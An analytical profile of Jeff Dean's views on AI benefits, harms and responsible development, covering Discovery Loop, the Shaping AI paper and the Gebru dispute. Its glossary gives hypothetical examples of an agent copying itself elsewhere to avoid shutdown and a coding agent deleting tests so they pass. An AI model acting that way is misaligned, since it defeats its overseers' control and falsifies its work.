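# Jeff Dean's views on the risks, benefits and responsible development of AI

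## Who Jeff Dean is and where he has stated his views

Jeffrey Dean (born 1968) is an American computer scientist who worked at Google from 1999 to August 2026 and led its AI research for years. He now runs Discovery Loop, a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI systems to carry out scientific experiments, beginning with experiments on AI itself. Commentators often consider him sceptical that AI could destroy humanity, although in February 2025 he placed himself "somewhere in the middle". His opinions matter because few people have had as much influence on how companies build AI, and because his new company aims to automate AI research, which many safety researchers consider dangerous.

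### Career at Google

Dean came to AI from engineering very large computer systems. He writes in his Google staff profile, *Jeffrey Dean*, that he earned his first degree at the University of Minnesota in 1990, with one honours thesis on training neural networks and another on the economic impact of HIV/AIDS. He then wrote forecasting software for the World Health Organization's AIDS programme, and in 1996 he finished a doctorate on compilers at the University of Washington. He joined Google in mid-1999, when it had about two dozen employees. Much of his early work there was on software that spreads one job over thousands of machines, such as MapReduce for processing data and Bigtable for storing it.

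In 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, a team that studied neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The team's early advantage was the size of its networks. Its first training system, DistBelief, handled networks with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) when the largest in the published literature had 10 to 50 million. Dean was later a main designer of TensorFlow, the machine-learning software that Google released for free in 2015, and he argued inside the company for releasing it. In April 2018 he became head of Google's AI division, where he counts research on bias, fairness and interpretability among the work he steered.

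Dean's role changed in April 2023, when Google merged Brain with DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive of the combined Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. 9to5Google (2023) quoted the company's description of Dean's new job as an "elevated role" reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. A Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives, *Google Merges DeepMind, Brain Research Units as AI Race Intensifies* (2023), cited two unnamed people who said that Dean would move out of management. Both accounts can be true, since a chief scientist can report to the chief executive without running a division.

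The second account matters more for working out what Dean thinks. Hassabis ran the laboratory after April 2023, so its safety policies are weak evidence of what Dean wanted. Dean remained involved in the work as one of the co-leads of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. In the memo that Google DeepMind (2023) published on the day of the merger, Hassabis also named Dean and Legg among the five people who would choose the new unit's scientific board.

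Pichai announced Dean's departure in a memo on 5 August 2026, writing that Dean wanted "to try something new", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind on the same day. A Google spokesperson told reporters that the two moves were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Axios also reported that by that summer a major Gemini model was months late and several employees had publicly resigned over an April contract with the Pentagon.

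Dean gave different reasons for leaving. According to GeekWire, he told Wired that the idea for the company had come together only in recent weeks. He also suggested to the New York Times that his own company would have more freedom than a publicly traded one. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests." Neither statement suggests that he left to protest Google's conduct on safety.

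### Discovery Loop

Three Google colleagues left with Dean to found the company, where he is chief executive. Sanjay Ghemawat had been his programming partner for more than two decades, Oriol Vinyals was a research vice-president at Google DeepMind and a co-lead of Gemini, and Quoc Le was a co-founder of Google Brain.

In *Continuous Exploration*, Discovery Loop's statement of purpose, the founders argue that science moves slowly because people do its repetitive part by hand. A researcher proposes an experiment, sets it up, runs it, examines the results and adjusts the next one. The founders want AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step) to do all of this, running thousands of experiments at once. They will start with machine learning, using the agents first to improve Discovery Loop's own models and software.

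A practical reason for this order is that machine learning experiments run entirely on computers and end in a score, so an agent can often learn from one within hours, whereas a new drug has to be tested in a laboratory and then in patients. The founders limit their claim to learning loops "with measurable outcomes". Their later targets include better medicines, economical solar energy and clean water, and come from the Grand Challenges, a list of fourteen problems drawn up by the US National Academy of Engineering.

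Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Its directors can weigh that purpose against profit, which fits Dean's remark to the New York Times. Dean has publicly described the company's purpose as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world faster. Neither that purpose nor the company's legal form requires any particular safety practice.

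On 2 December 2026 the company closed a $1.2 billion seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the company did not disclose its valuation; Business Insider had reported talks in August at around $10 billion. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Google's parent company Alphabet took part. More than 200 individuals also invested, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton has warned for years that AI may escape human control, and LeCun has dismissed that fear, so the list of backers does not reveal the company's position on risk.

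Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, gave the first account of how the company has spent the money. The company has 43 staff. Within days of the launch, they built their own tools for storing code, scheduling jobs and running coding agents, and the agents have since completed more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on the company's models and infrastructure. Dean wrote that these tools give the company complete control over how code changes are made and where experiments run. He did not say who reviews the changes or what would lead someone to stop a loop. He also wrote that staff productivity is at least ten times what the founders had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name.

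### The terms of the debate

**Near-term harms** are those that current AI systems cause or can cause, such as bias, misinformation, surveillance and automated hacking. For example, a recruitment program might mark down women's applications because it learned from a company's past hiring.

**Existential risk** is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The extreme case would be an AI system that designed and released a virus able to kill everyone. The definition also covers a world where people survive but machines make every important decision and nobody can take that power back.

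**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. One example would be an agent that copied itself to outside computers so that its operators could not switch it off. Loss of control may be local and temporary, in which case it is a serious accident but not an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, if a person deliberately used an obedient AI system to make a weapon. A speaker can therefore worry a good deal about one and little about the other.

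**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests is misaligned in a small way if it deletes the tests instead of fixing the program.

**AGI**, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most mental tasks. A single system would qualify if it could draft a contract, diagnose an illness and plan a research project as well as the people who do these jobs. Definitions vary a great deal, so two people who predict different dates for AGI may disagree only about what the term means.

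**Recursive self-improvement** is a process in which AI improves the methods used to build AI, and each improvement speeds the next. Google is a partial example. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind from Hassabis, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that such advances had driven the rapid run of Gemini 4 releases. Faisal (2026) explained in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems there help researchers design new models, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own. Discovery Loop's 5,000 loops meet the first half of the definition, since AI agents are improving the company's AI. Dean has published no figures showing whether each round speeds the next.

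### Where Dean has stated his views

Most of what Dean has said publicly about AI dates from his years as a Google executive, and much of it appeared under Google's name. The company's blog has an author page for him, *Jeff Dean*, which introduces him by his corporate title. For several years he also wrote a long post each January or so summing up the previous year's research. These posts show what he was willing to endorse publicly, but they are much weaker evidence of what worried him. They were meant to present colleagues' achievements, and a large listed company seldom lets an executive speculate about disaster on its own website. Finding little about extinction in them would therefore be almost no evidence of Dean's own views on it.

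Dean may sincerely hold the views he states on Google's behalf. At a conference in July 2024, Fortune (2024) asked him about a report on Google's emissions. He answered that AI was getting more than its fair share of the blame and that Google stood by its goal of clean energy by the end of 2030. Any Google executive would probably have given a similar answer, but Dean had already co-written technical papers on the carbon emissions of machine learning, and in his staff profile he calls the subject "rife with misinformation". The view seems to be his own as well as Google's, though he also wrote the papers while working there, so they are not conclusive evidence.

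It is also hard to tell how closely a co-authored paper matches Dean's own views. The most important one for his views on policy is *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, which he wrote with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the California Supreme Court who sits on the board of an AI company; John Hennessy, who chairs the board of Alphabet; and several other colleagues. Each author presumably accepted the text, but any one of them might have put a point more strongly or left it out. Talks about the paper also require care over who said what. HLFF's *Shaping AI for the People*, an account of a presentation by Dean and his co-author David Patterson, includes Patterson's story about a friend who argued with an AI system until he ran out of conspiracy theories. It would be a mistake to quote that story as Dean's evidence.

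Long interviews reveal more of what he thinks, because the interviewer chooses the questions and can press for an answer. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel questioned him and a fellow Google researcher on subjects from the early search engine to AGI. Dean can be frank in this setting. On 7 August 2026, the day after his last day at Google, he spoke at Stanford with Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who works on AI security. According to 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), a Chinese report of the talk, he named two early design mistakes in TensorFlow, one of his best-known projects. Such reports translate his English into Chinese, so they can establish the substance of a remark but not its exact wording.

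In the autumn of 2026, Dean and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li discussed whether Silicon Valley has overhyped recursive self-improvement (新浪科技, *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞*, 2026). Dean lists Li among the investors in Discovery Loop. She is also a scientific partner of Radical Ventures, as Jacobs mentioned in August in the firm's newsletter, *Radical Reads*. These ties do not discredit the conversation, but they gave her less reason than an outsider to press him on the dangers of his business.

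His posts on X, the social network, come from a personal account and give his exact words, but they are not private opinions, since he also uses the account for business. His thread announcing Discovery Loop included slides from his presentation to investors and an appeal for job applicants. On the same day, he posted part of his farewell note to Google's staff, in which he called working with them "an absolute pleasure" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026).

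Dean has therefore been under different pressures since August 2026. He no longer needs Google's approval for what he says, but Alphabet owns part of his company and Google supplies its computing power for at least the first year, so he has reason to avoid a quarrel with them. He is also raising money for automated AI research, and he benefits if the public believes that the method is powerful and that people can control it. His reassurances about it therefore deserve somewhat less weight. How much less is hard to judge, because founders sometimes emphasize danger too, to show how powerful their technology is. Statements that went against his interest when he made them deserve more weight, as do views that he held at Google and has repeated since he left.

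## The benefits Dean expects and his case for steering AI

Dean's fullest public case for what AI could do for people is *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, a 30-page paper that he signed with eight others in December 2024. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) urge AI researchers to choose public goals and work towards them, and propose 18 to start with. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, ran a twelve-page version as its cover story in January 2026.

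Two of the authors, John Hennessy and David Patterson, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Another, Andy Konwinski, co-founded the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity. The group interviewed two dozen experts, including Barack Obama on governance and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins with AI.

### The argument

The authors begin with the premise that AI could do great good or great harm, which few people in the debate would reject. They assume that progress will continue or speed up.

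Their next premise, about who steers AI now, is that commercial interest "tends to be the predominant guiding factor" with widely used technologies such as cars and computer chips. Without accusing companies of bad faith, they worry that the market leaves some useful work undone, and that harms often become visible only once a product is widely used. Their main example is social networks.

They then reject both a hands-off attitude, which would leave these problems unaddressed, and overregulation, which would lose benefits. They suggest that careful use of existing law might deal with 80% to 90% of the policy problems, since fraud is illegal with or without AI and American regulators already oversee medical devices that contain AI. They want new rules for the gaps, such as safety tests for AI that manages power grids.

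They conclude from this that practitioners should deliberately aim AI at the common good. Their premises show that somebody besides the market should help choose the goals, but not that AI researchers are the right people to do it. The authors partly answer this objection by proposing a partnership between government, industry and universities.

### The method and the passage on AGI

Cuéllar and colleagues avoid forecasting because experts have a poor record of predicting what a technology will do in the long run. They ask what AI could achieve if people directed their efforts well, and they set a concrete research target, or milestone, for each answer. They chose seven fields where academic research could make a difference. They gave self-driving cars lower priority because investors already spend billions on them.

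The authors discuss AGI in about half a page. They favour a definition that combines breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) with depth (what share of people it outperforms). A "competent" system beats more than 50% of people at a task, an "expert" one more than 90% and a "virtuoso" more than 99%. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. The authors write that AGI deserves the attention it gets, but they don't discuss it further, except to say that progress towards it may accelerate both the benefits and the risks in the rest of the paper.

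The paper is therefore poor evidence of what Dean thinks about existential risk, although he has since pointed to it when answering a question about AI takeover. Its authors chose to write about other subjects and did not assess how large that risk is.

### Employment

The authors hope AI will make workers more productive in fields where higher productivity creates jobs. Whether higher productivity creates jobs depends on demand, which is elastic if people buy much more when the price falls and inelastic if they buy only a little more.

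Suppose 100 bookkeepers each complete 10 sets of accounts a week at $100 a set. AI then doubles each bookkeeper's output, and competition halves the price.

| | Before AI | After AI, elastic demand | After AI, inelastic demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per set | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Sets sold per week | 1,000 | 2,828 | 1,414 |
| Sets per bookkeeper | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Bookkeepers needed | 100 | 141 | 71 |

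Each bookkeeper still brings in $1,000 a week, so the number of jobs grows only if customers spend more in total than before. More generally, if productivity rises by a factor *k* and the price falls by the same factor, the quantity sold rises by a factor of *k*^ε and the number of jobs changes by a factor of *k*^(ε−1), where ε is the elasticity of demand. The number of jobs grows when ε is above 1, and shrinks when it is below 1. The table uses ε values of 1.5 and 0.5.

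Cuéllar and colleagues support the idea with American job figures. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet their number rose elevenfold, and the number of commercial airline pilots rose eightfold. But the number of typists fell about fiftyfold, and agriculture lost three-quarters of its jobs between 1940 and 2020. The authors believe demand for education and healthcare is elastic too.

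These figures show that productivity and employment can rise together, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The number of programmers grew partly because people found new uses for computers, which is different from buying more of the same thing at a lower price. The figures also end two years before ChatGPT was released. More seriously, the calculation assumes that a person still does each job with the help of a tool. If an AI system can produce the accounts alone, bookkeepers will lose their work even if customers buy ten times as many.

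The authors expect job losses where demand is inelastic, and they admit that retraining adults has "had a poor track record". Growth does not guarantee that ordinary workers gain, either. Since the 1970s, average pay in the United States has kept up with productivity, but median pay has not. The authors reject government subsidy as a long-term solution. One of their two milestones is a forecaster that would show displaced workers which jobs are growing. The other is rapid upskilling, the only milestone for which they drafted full prize rules.

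The upskilling prize would pay $1 million for a training course of three to six months that raises the pay of full-time workers earning at most $30,000 by at least $15,000 a year. At least half of the entrants must finish, at least half of the finishers must get the raise, and at least 100 people must succeed. A course with 400 entrants, 200 finishers and 100 successes could win, although three-quarters of its entrants had missed the target. The judges would get pay records from before and after the course but no comparison group, so they could not tell how many trainees would have found better jobs anyway. This is odd, because the authors recommend randomised trials, which assign the new treatment by chance, for other high-stakes uses of AI.

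### Education

In education, Dean and his co-authors hope AI will ease teacher shortages and eventually give every child a tutor in the child's own language. They had some encouraging evidence. In a randomised trial at Harvard, physics students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in an active-learning class, and in less time. Gains in schools were smaller. When an AI system advised human tutors, their pupils improved by 4% overall, and the pupils of lower-rated tutors improved by 9%.

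They fear that the gap between rich and poor schools will widen if the better-off pupils are the ones who use the tools. They also doubt that most children would use a tutor without a teacher's encouragement. IBM spent $100 million on a tutoring system that failed because many students would not use it.

For this reason, their first milestone is a teacher's aide that helps with tasks such as lesson plans and grading. The others are a platform for testing teaching methods and a worldwide tutor. They would judge the aide by hours saved and teachers' satisfaction, which are much easier to measure than learning. But the aide could do well on both measures while pupils learned no more than before, or even less.

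### Healthcare

Cuéllar and colleagues cite figures showing that about 15% of diagnoses in the United States are wrong and that such errors contribute to roughly a tenth of deaths. Poorer countries also have too few doctors. Honduras has 0.5 for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.6 in the United States. The authors hope AI can reduce errors and let nurses do more where doctors are scarce.

They fear that clinicians will trust AI too much, for example when it finds some tumours and misses others. Some systems have also worked less well for people with darker skin. They want professionals to keep the final decision because they think people and AI make different mistakes and can correct each other.

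The evidence for that safeguard is mixed. In a skin cancer study, clinicians identified 86% of cancers with AI and 81% without it. But the authors acknowledge in a footnote that another study found AI did better alone than with a doctor. Their first guideline in 2024 was that people and AI can do more as a team than either can alone. The 2026 version has the more defensible claim that teams "can generally do more".

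Their first milestone is again to reduce paperwork, here with a healthcare aide. The next milestones are a system for one important task, such as predicting which intensive-care patients will deteriorate, and a broad system that can combine images, laboratory results and health records.

### Science

The authors are most hopeful about science, where they also say the least about harm. AlphaFold, the system behind Jumper's Nobel Prize, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of building blocks, and more than two million scientists have used it. Another AI system forecasts floods up to five days ahead in over 80 countries. In a test with American Airlines, a third system helped pilots avoid the conditions that form contrails, the heat-trapping clouds behind aircraft, and contrails fell by 54%.

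The most ambitious forecast in the paper comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks powerful AI could let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Jumper told the authors that a lack of good data limits such progress. AlphaFold depended on a public database of 200,000 protein structures that scientists had been building since 1971, and few fields have anything as good.

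One milestone is a breakthrough that helps meet the United Nations' development goals, such as those on hunger and health. The other is an aide that drafts grant applications and summarises new papers, followed by an AI collaborator that works with a human scientist. The authors want the human involved "to ensure safety and affordability". They mention that AI could help someone design weapons, but only when discussing governance, so they never weigh that danger against the benefits of faster progress in biology.

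### What Dean himself has stressed

Dean also joined the discussion at a dinner about the paper in February 2025, as Konwinski (2025) described in *laude salon*. That September, he and Patterson presented the paper at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, an annual meeting of prizewinning and young researchers in mathematics and computing. Their abstract, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of People*, lists only the two of them as authors and repeats the paper's central claim that focused efforts can still increase the benefits of AI and reduce its harms.

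According to HLFF's report of the talk, Dean told the audience that "AI focused on human productivity is better than labor replacement." He also wanted developers to "remove drudgery from current tasks and only then move to new AI innovation".

The second remark commits him to an order of work, and it is in some tension with Discovery Loop, where he wants AI agents to run whole experiments. He could reply that setting up experiments by hand is drudgery too, though deciding what to test next is harder to describe that way. Patterson made the case for the upskilling prize. The predictions of a century of science in a decade and of doubled economic growth also came from people other than Dean, and the report does not quote him endorsing either.

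### Prizes, research centres and what followed

Cuéllar and colleagues planned an inducement prize of at least $1 million for every milestone, to go to the first team to reach it. As evidence that inducement prizes work, they list 18 earlier ones. Sponsors awarded 12, half of them within about three years. One sponsor made a partial award, two made none, and three competitions were still open.

This is a good record, but it shows less than the authors suggest. They picked 18 examples, when the US government alone has backed more than 1,300 such prizes. An award also proves only that somebody met the target, not that meeting it helped the public.

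Where too little research exists for a prize to work, they recommend centres that bring several disciplines together for three to five years, like the laboratories Patterson ran at Berkeley. In 2026 they added advance market commitments, in which a government or company promises to buy a product before it exists. They want people who grew rich in the computer industry to fund the prizes and centres.

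Konwinski has since founded the Laude Institute, a nonprofit, with a pledge of $100 million. Its first grant programme, Moonshots, covers four themes from the paper: science, healthcare, civic discourse and retraining. On 15 April 2026, Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) named eight winning teams from about 125 proposals. Each received $250,000 and six months to plan a larger laboratory. Smaller grants to 17 other teams brought the first round's total to $4.1 million. One winning team is extending AI weather forecasts to farmers in poor countries, and another is building a virtual teacher for skilled trades.

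Laude Institute's *Moonshots* also required each winning team to design an inducement prize for others to pursue. In November the Center for Edge Medicine (2026) announced that it was one of four teams selected to run a laboratory. It will use its $10 million to combine data from wearable sensors with medical records. So far the money has paid for research plans and laboratories rather than prizes for 18 finished milestones. Dean sat on the 27-member selection committee with four of his co-authors.

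### Are the two poles real?

The authors place themselves between "accelerationists" and "doomers". On the project's website, Shaping AI, they say they started the project out of frustration with this standoff. Some people do want AI to advance as fast as possible, and others expect it to kill everyone and want to halt it, but the authors do not name anyone in either camp or answer their arguments. They also slant the choice by contrasting a hands-off attitude with "overregulation", since nobody campaigns for too much regulation and the dispute is about how much is enough.

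Many people fit neither label. Amodei has warned of catastrophe while building some of the most capable models, and Cuéllar and colleagues consulted him. Hinton, who has also warned about AI, commented on their work. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction can agree with everything in the paper about teachers and nurses and still want development to stop until the risk is lower. Cuéllar and colleagues don't answer that objection because they left AGI out of the paper.

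Other critics think both camps already get too much attention. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) recommends an article by Émile Torres, who compares effective accelerationism with effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about existential risk. Torres finds their visions of the future "more or less identical". In another article DAIR recommends, Ethan Zuckerman argues that the quarrel overshadows more important questions, such as whose values AI systems carry.

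This criticism applies less to the paper, most of which is about jobs, schools, clinics and false information. In 2024 the authors also gave examples of biased systems, including speech recognition that worked less well for Black speakers. In the 2026 version they dropped those examples and replaced "mitigate bias" with "mitigate unfairness". Lack of space could explain the cuts, but it is unlikely to explain the new wording.

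### Can voluntary effort outweigh commercial pressure?

Konwinski's whole pledge is much smaller than private investment in AI. Cuéllar and colleagues compare that investment to the Manhattan Project, which cost $27 billion in today's money, and to the Moon landings, which cost $318 billion. The pledge is less than 0.4% of the smaller figure.

Research can have effects out of proportion to its cost. Patterson claims that $100 million of public money for his laboratories led to more than a trillion dollars of economic value. His examples include RISC, a simpler design for computer processors, and Spark, software for processing large amounts of data. Both suggest that a small laboratory can give companies something they want, but they don't show that it can persuade companies to give up something profitable.

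The advice to help workers instead of replacing them has the same problem. If helping them brings larger gains, as the authors believe, companies will do it for profit and need little steering. Where replacement is cheaper, nothing in the voluntary part of the plan would stop an employer from choosing it. The authors' own historical examples suggest a role for government. American agencies set car safety and emissions standards that single manufacturers might have struggled to set alone, and in 1965 two government programmes used more than 95% of all chips.

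Another worry is that industry may steer the researchers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, argues that companies can influence science without corrupting anyone, by funding the people and topics that suit them. He counted eight committee members on teams that won money in the first round of Moonshots. He also found that the programme included $17.25 million from the National Science Foundation, although the authors had written in 2024 that all of the institute's donations would come from people who had profited from computer science research.

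Bak-Coleman does not accuse Dean of anything improper, and Dean was not among the winners. Members may have stayed out of decisions about their own teams. Some of the projects, such as forecasts for poor farmers, have no obvious connection to AI companies' interests. Still, the choice of themes gives Bak-Coleman's argument some support. The original 18 milestones included practical audits of AI systems, a way to share revenue with copyright owners, and an international agency to detect deepfakes. All three could have imposed costs or scrutiny on AI companies, and none became one of the four Moonshots themes.

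## Harms that AI already causes and Dean's record on responsible development

Google published its AI Principles, a set of voluntary rules for its own work, in June 2018, two months after Dean became head of its AI division. Dean promoted them for years, so they are a fair standard for judging how he has dealt with near-term harms.

### The AI Principles and Dean's standard

Pichai announced seven aims, which included avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and being accountable to people. A second list, headed "Applications we will not pursue", covered technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Google would still pursue technology that might cause overall harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It made no exception for weapons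 or surveillance, though Pichai said the company would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The bans followed a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and they cost Google money. The company let the Maven contract lapse. According to Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over Google's later military work, it also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year because of the Principles (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, 2026).

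In his review of Google's 2018 research, Dean described the Principles as a framework for evaluating the company's own AI and said that best practice on bias and accountability would change as researchers learned more. His review of 2020 listed practical results, such as a tool for inspecting how language models behave and methods for measuring gender stereotypes in them.

Dean's later statements follow the same approach. Cuéllar and colleagues want monitoring after release, as well as randomised trials for high-stakes uses, to check that AI is safe and does not harm bystanders. They accept looser checks for lower-risk uses such as tools for programmers. In July 2024, Dean said Google would first give Astra, an assistant that can see through a phone's camera, to a small group of testers in case it had "unforeseen consequences" (Goldman, 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*).

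Dean mostly treats responsible development as a method of measuring harms, reducing them, releasing systems in stages and continuing to check them. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it gives much less guidance about a system that works exactly as its buyer intends. A surveillance program can pass every accuracy test and still be wrong to build, and the 2018 bans provided guidance for such cases.

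Google removed its bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced the new text, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Fortune (2025) reported. The new text still commits Google to human oversight, international law and human rights. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

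That test had applied to only one item on the 2018 list. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis reasonably answers that people who set strict limits years ahead will probably set them in the wrong places. But Google could have revised its limits on weapons and surveillance instead of deleting them.

Dean was not an author of the announcement. The best evidence of his view is a post on X a year later saying that he still backed a 2018 commitment against lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). He had signed a separate pledge on such weapons in 2018, so the post shows that he had not changed his mind about them, but it does not show whether he opposed the revision.

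### The dispute with Timnit Gebru

The most damaging episode of Dean's time in charge began with a paper from his own division. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had already become known for measuring bias. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

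In autumn 2020, Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was building and already using in its search engine. Bender, Gebru and colleagues published it in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that the people harmed by the environmental effects of such models are often not those who benefit from them, and asked whether it was fair for flood victims in Sudan to bear the harm from ever larger models of English.

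They also argued that a huge collection of web text does not represent humanity. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site where 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. A model trained on such text can repeat its prejudices, and nobody can properly check a collection that large.

The title refers to their claim that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may trust fluent mistakes. The authors gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". They wanted developers to weigh these risks before building a model, and to collect no more data than they could document.

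Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. Dean explained why in an email to staff in December 2020, which he then made public. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", such as newer work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias.

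According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that she be told the names of everyone he and another manager had consulted about the paper. She had written that if the conditions were not met, she would agree on a date to leave. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," Dean wrote.

Gebru said that Dean had fired her and that she had not resigned. By her account, managers ordered the retraction without a proper discussion and would not say who had objected. She had offered to take her name off the paper if they explained the process, and to discuss a leaving date after her holiday if they refused. Google ended her employment during the holiday and also cited an email in which she had told colleagues that their diversity work was achieving nothing.

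The two accounts of Gebru's departure differ less than they seem to. Gebru had said that she might leave, and Google decided that she would leave at once, so it is misleading to say that she resigned.

Dean's objections to the paper are harder to dismiss, but they do not justify what Google did. If authors overlook relevant research, reviewers normally ask them to add it, and conferences let authors revise a paper before publication. Colleagues also said that Google often approved papers on a day's notice or less. Reuters reported the same month that Google had begun extra reviews of papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one of them. This makes it more plausible that Google objected partly to the paper's conclusions, but it does not prove that they motivated Dean.

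About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders signed a protest letter. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some people to question their place at Google, and promised a review. In February 2021 the company put Marian Croak, a Black engineer and vice-president, in charge of its work on responsible AI. Dean told staff that Google would tie senior managers' performance ratings partly to diversity goals and handle sensitive departures differently. He said he regretted the effect on colleagues, but Google did not publish the review's findings.

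On the day of Dean's message, Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of the Ethical AI team, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Gebru later founded the research institute DAIR.

### Energy and emissions

Dean's complaint about efficiency led to a research project. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had cited an estimate by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) that Google's automated search for a better language model design, in which a program tried many candidates, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year.

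In April 2021, Patterson, Dean and seven colleagues put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The earlier researchers had assumed that Google tested full-size models, when it had tested small ones, which inflated their estimate by a factor of about 19. They had also assumed average American hardware and electricity, which inflated it by a further factor of nearly five. Together, the two errors made the estimate 88 times too high.

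The correction is convincing because its authors had Google's records, and three of them had run the original search. Outsiders could not have known these details. Gebru could not have cited the correction, because it came out four months after Dean criticised her paper for neglecting such work.

Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, had emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the figure they had just corrected. They showed that a good choice of model, processor and location could cut emissions by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the concern about very large models remained.

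By December 2024, Dean and his co-authors on the Shaping AI paper had devoted an appendix to AI's electricity use. They put it at under a quarter of 1% of the world's total, about a tenth of what household devices such as televisions use. They also cited the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expected the growth in AI's electricity use to 2030 to be modest compared with growth from sources such as electric cars and air conditioning.

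Dean had made a similar argument in July 2024, after Google reported a 13% rise in emissions for 2023 and linked it to AI. He told Goldman's colleague Jeremy Kahn that AI was "a very small portion" of data-centre use but growing fast, and that critics blamed it for the growth in total use. He urged people to look at all the data but did not provide any.

AI can account for a small share of a company's electricity use and still cause most of the increase. For example, if AI uses 10 of a company's 100 units of electricity, and its use doubles while all other use grows by 5%, the total rises by 14.5 units, 10 of them from AI. Dean could therefore have been right about AI's share and wrong about its part in the increase, but outsiders could not tell without Google's figures.

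Later figures partly support each side. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that they would use just under 3% by 2030, with AI as the main cause of growth. Local strain can be greater than the world average suggests. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023. Google reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, while the emissions from powering them fell by 12%. Its total emissions still rose, to 51% above their 2019 level.

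Dean co-wrote an August 2025 Google study of the energy Gemini uses to answer text requests. Elsworth and colleagues (2025) found that the median request used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, and that this had fallen 33-fold in a year. The study supports Dean's claim about efficiency, but it doesn't show how much electricity Gemini uses in total, because a small number of very demanding requests may barely affect the median and Google did not say how many requests it handles.

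### Weapons and surveillance

Dean had personally signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the pledge. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, defined these weapons as ones that identify, target and kill people without a human making the final decision. This excluded remotely controlled drones and systems that only defend against other weapons. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" any effort to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, also signed.

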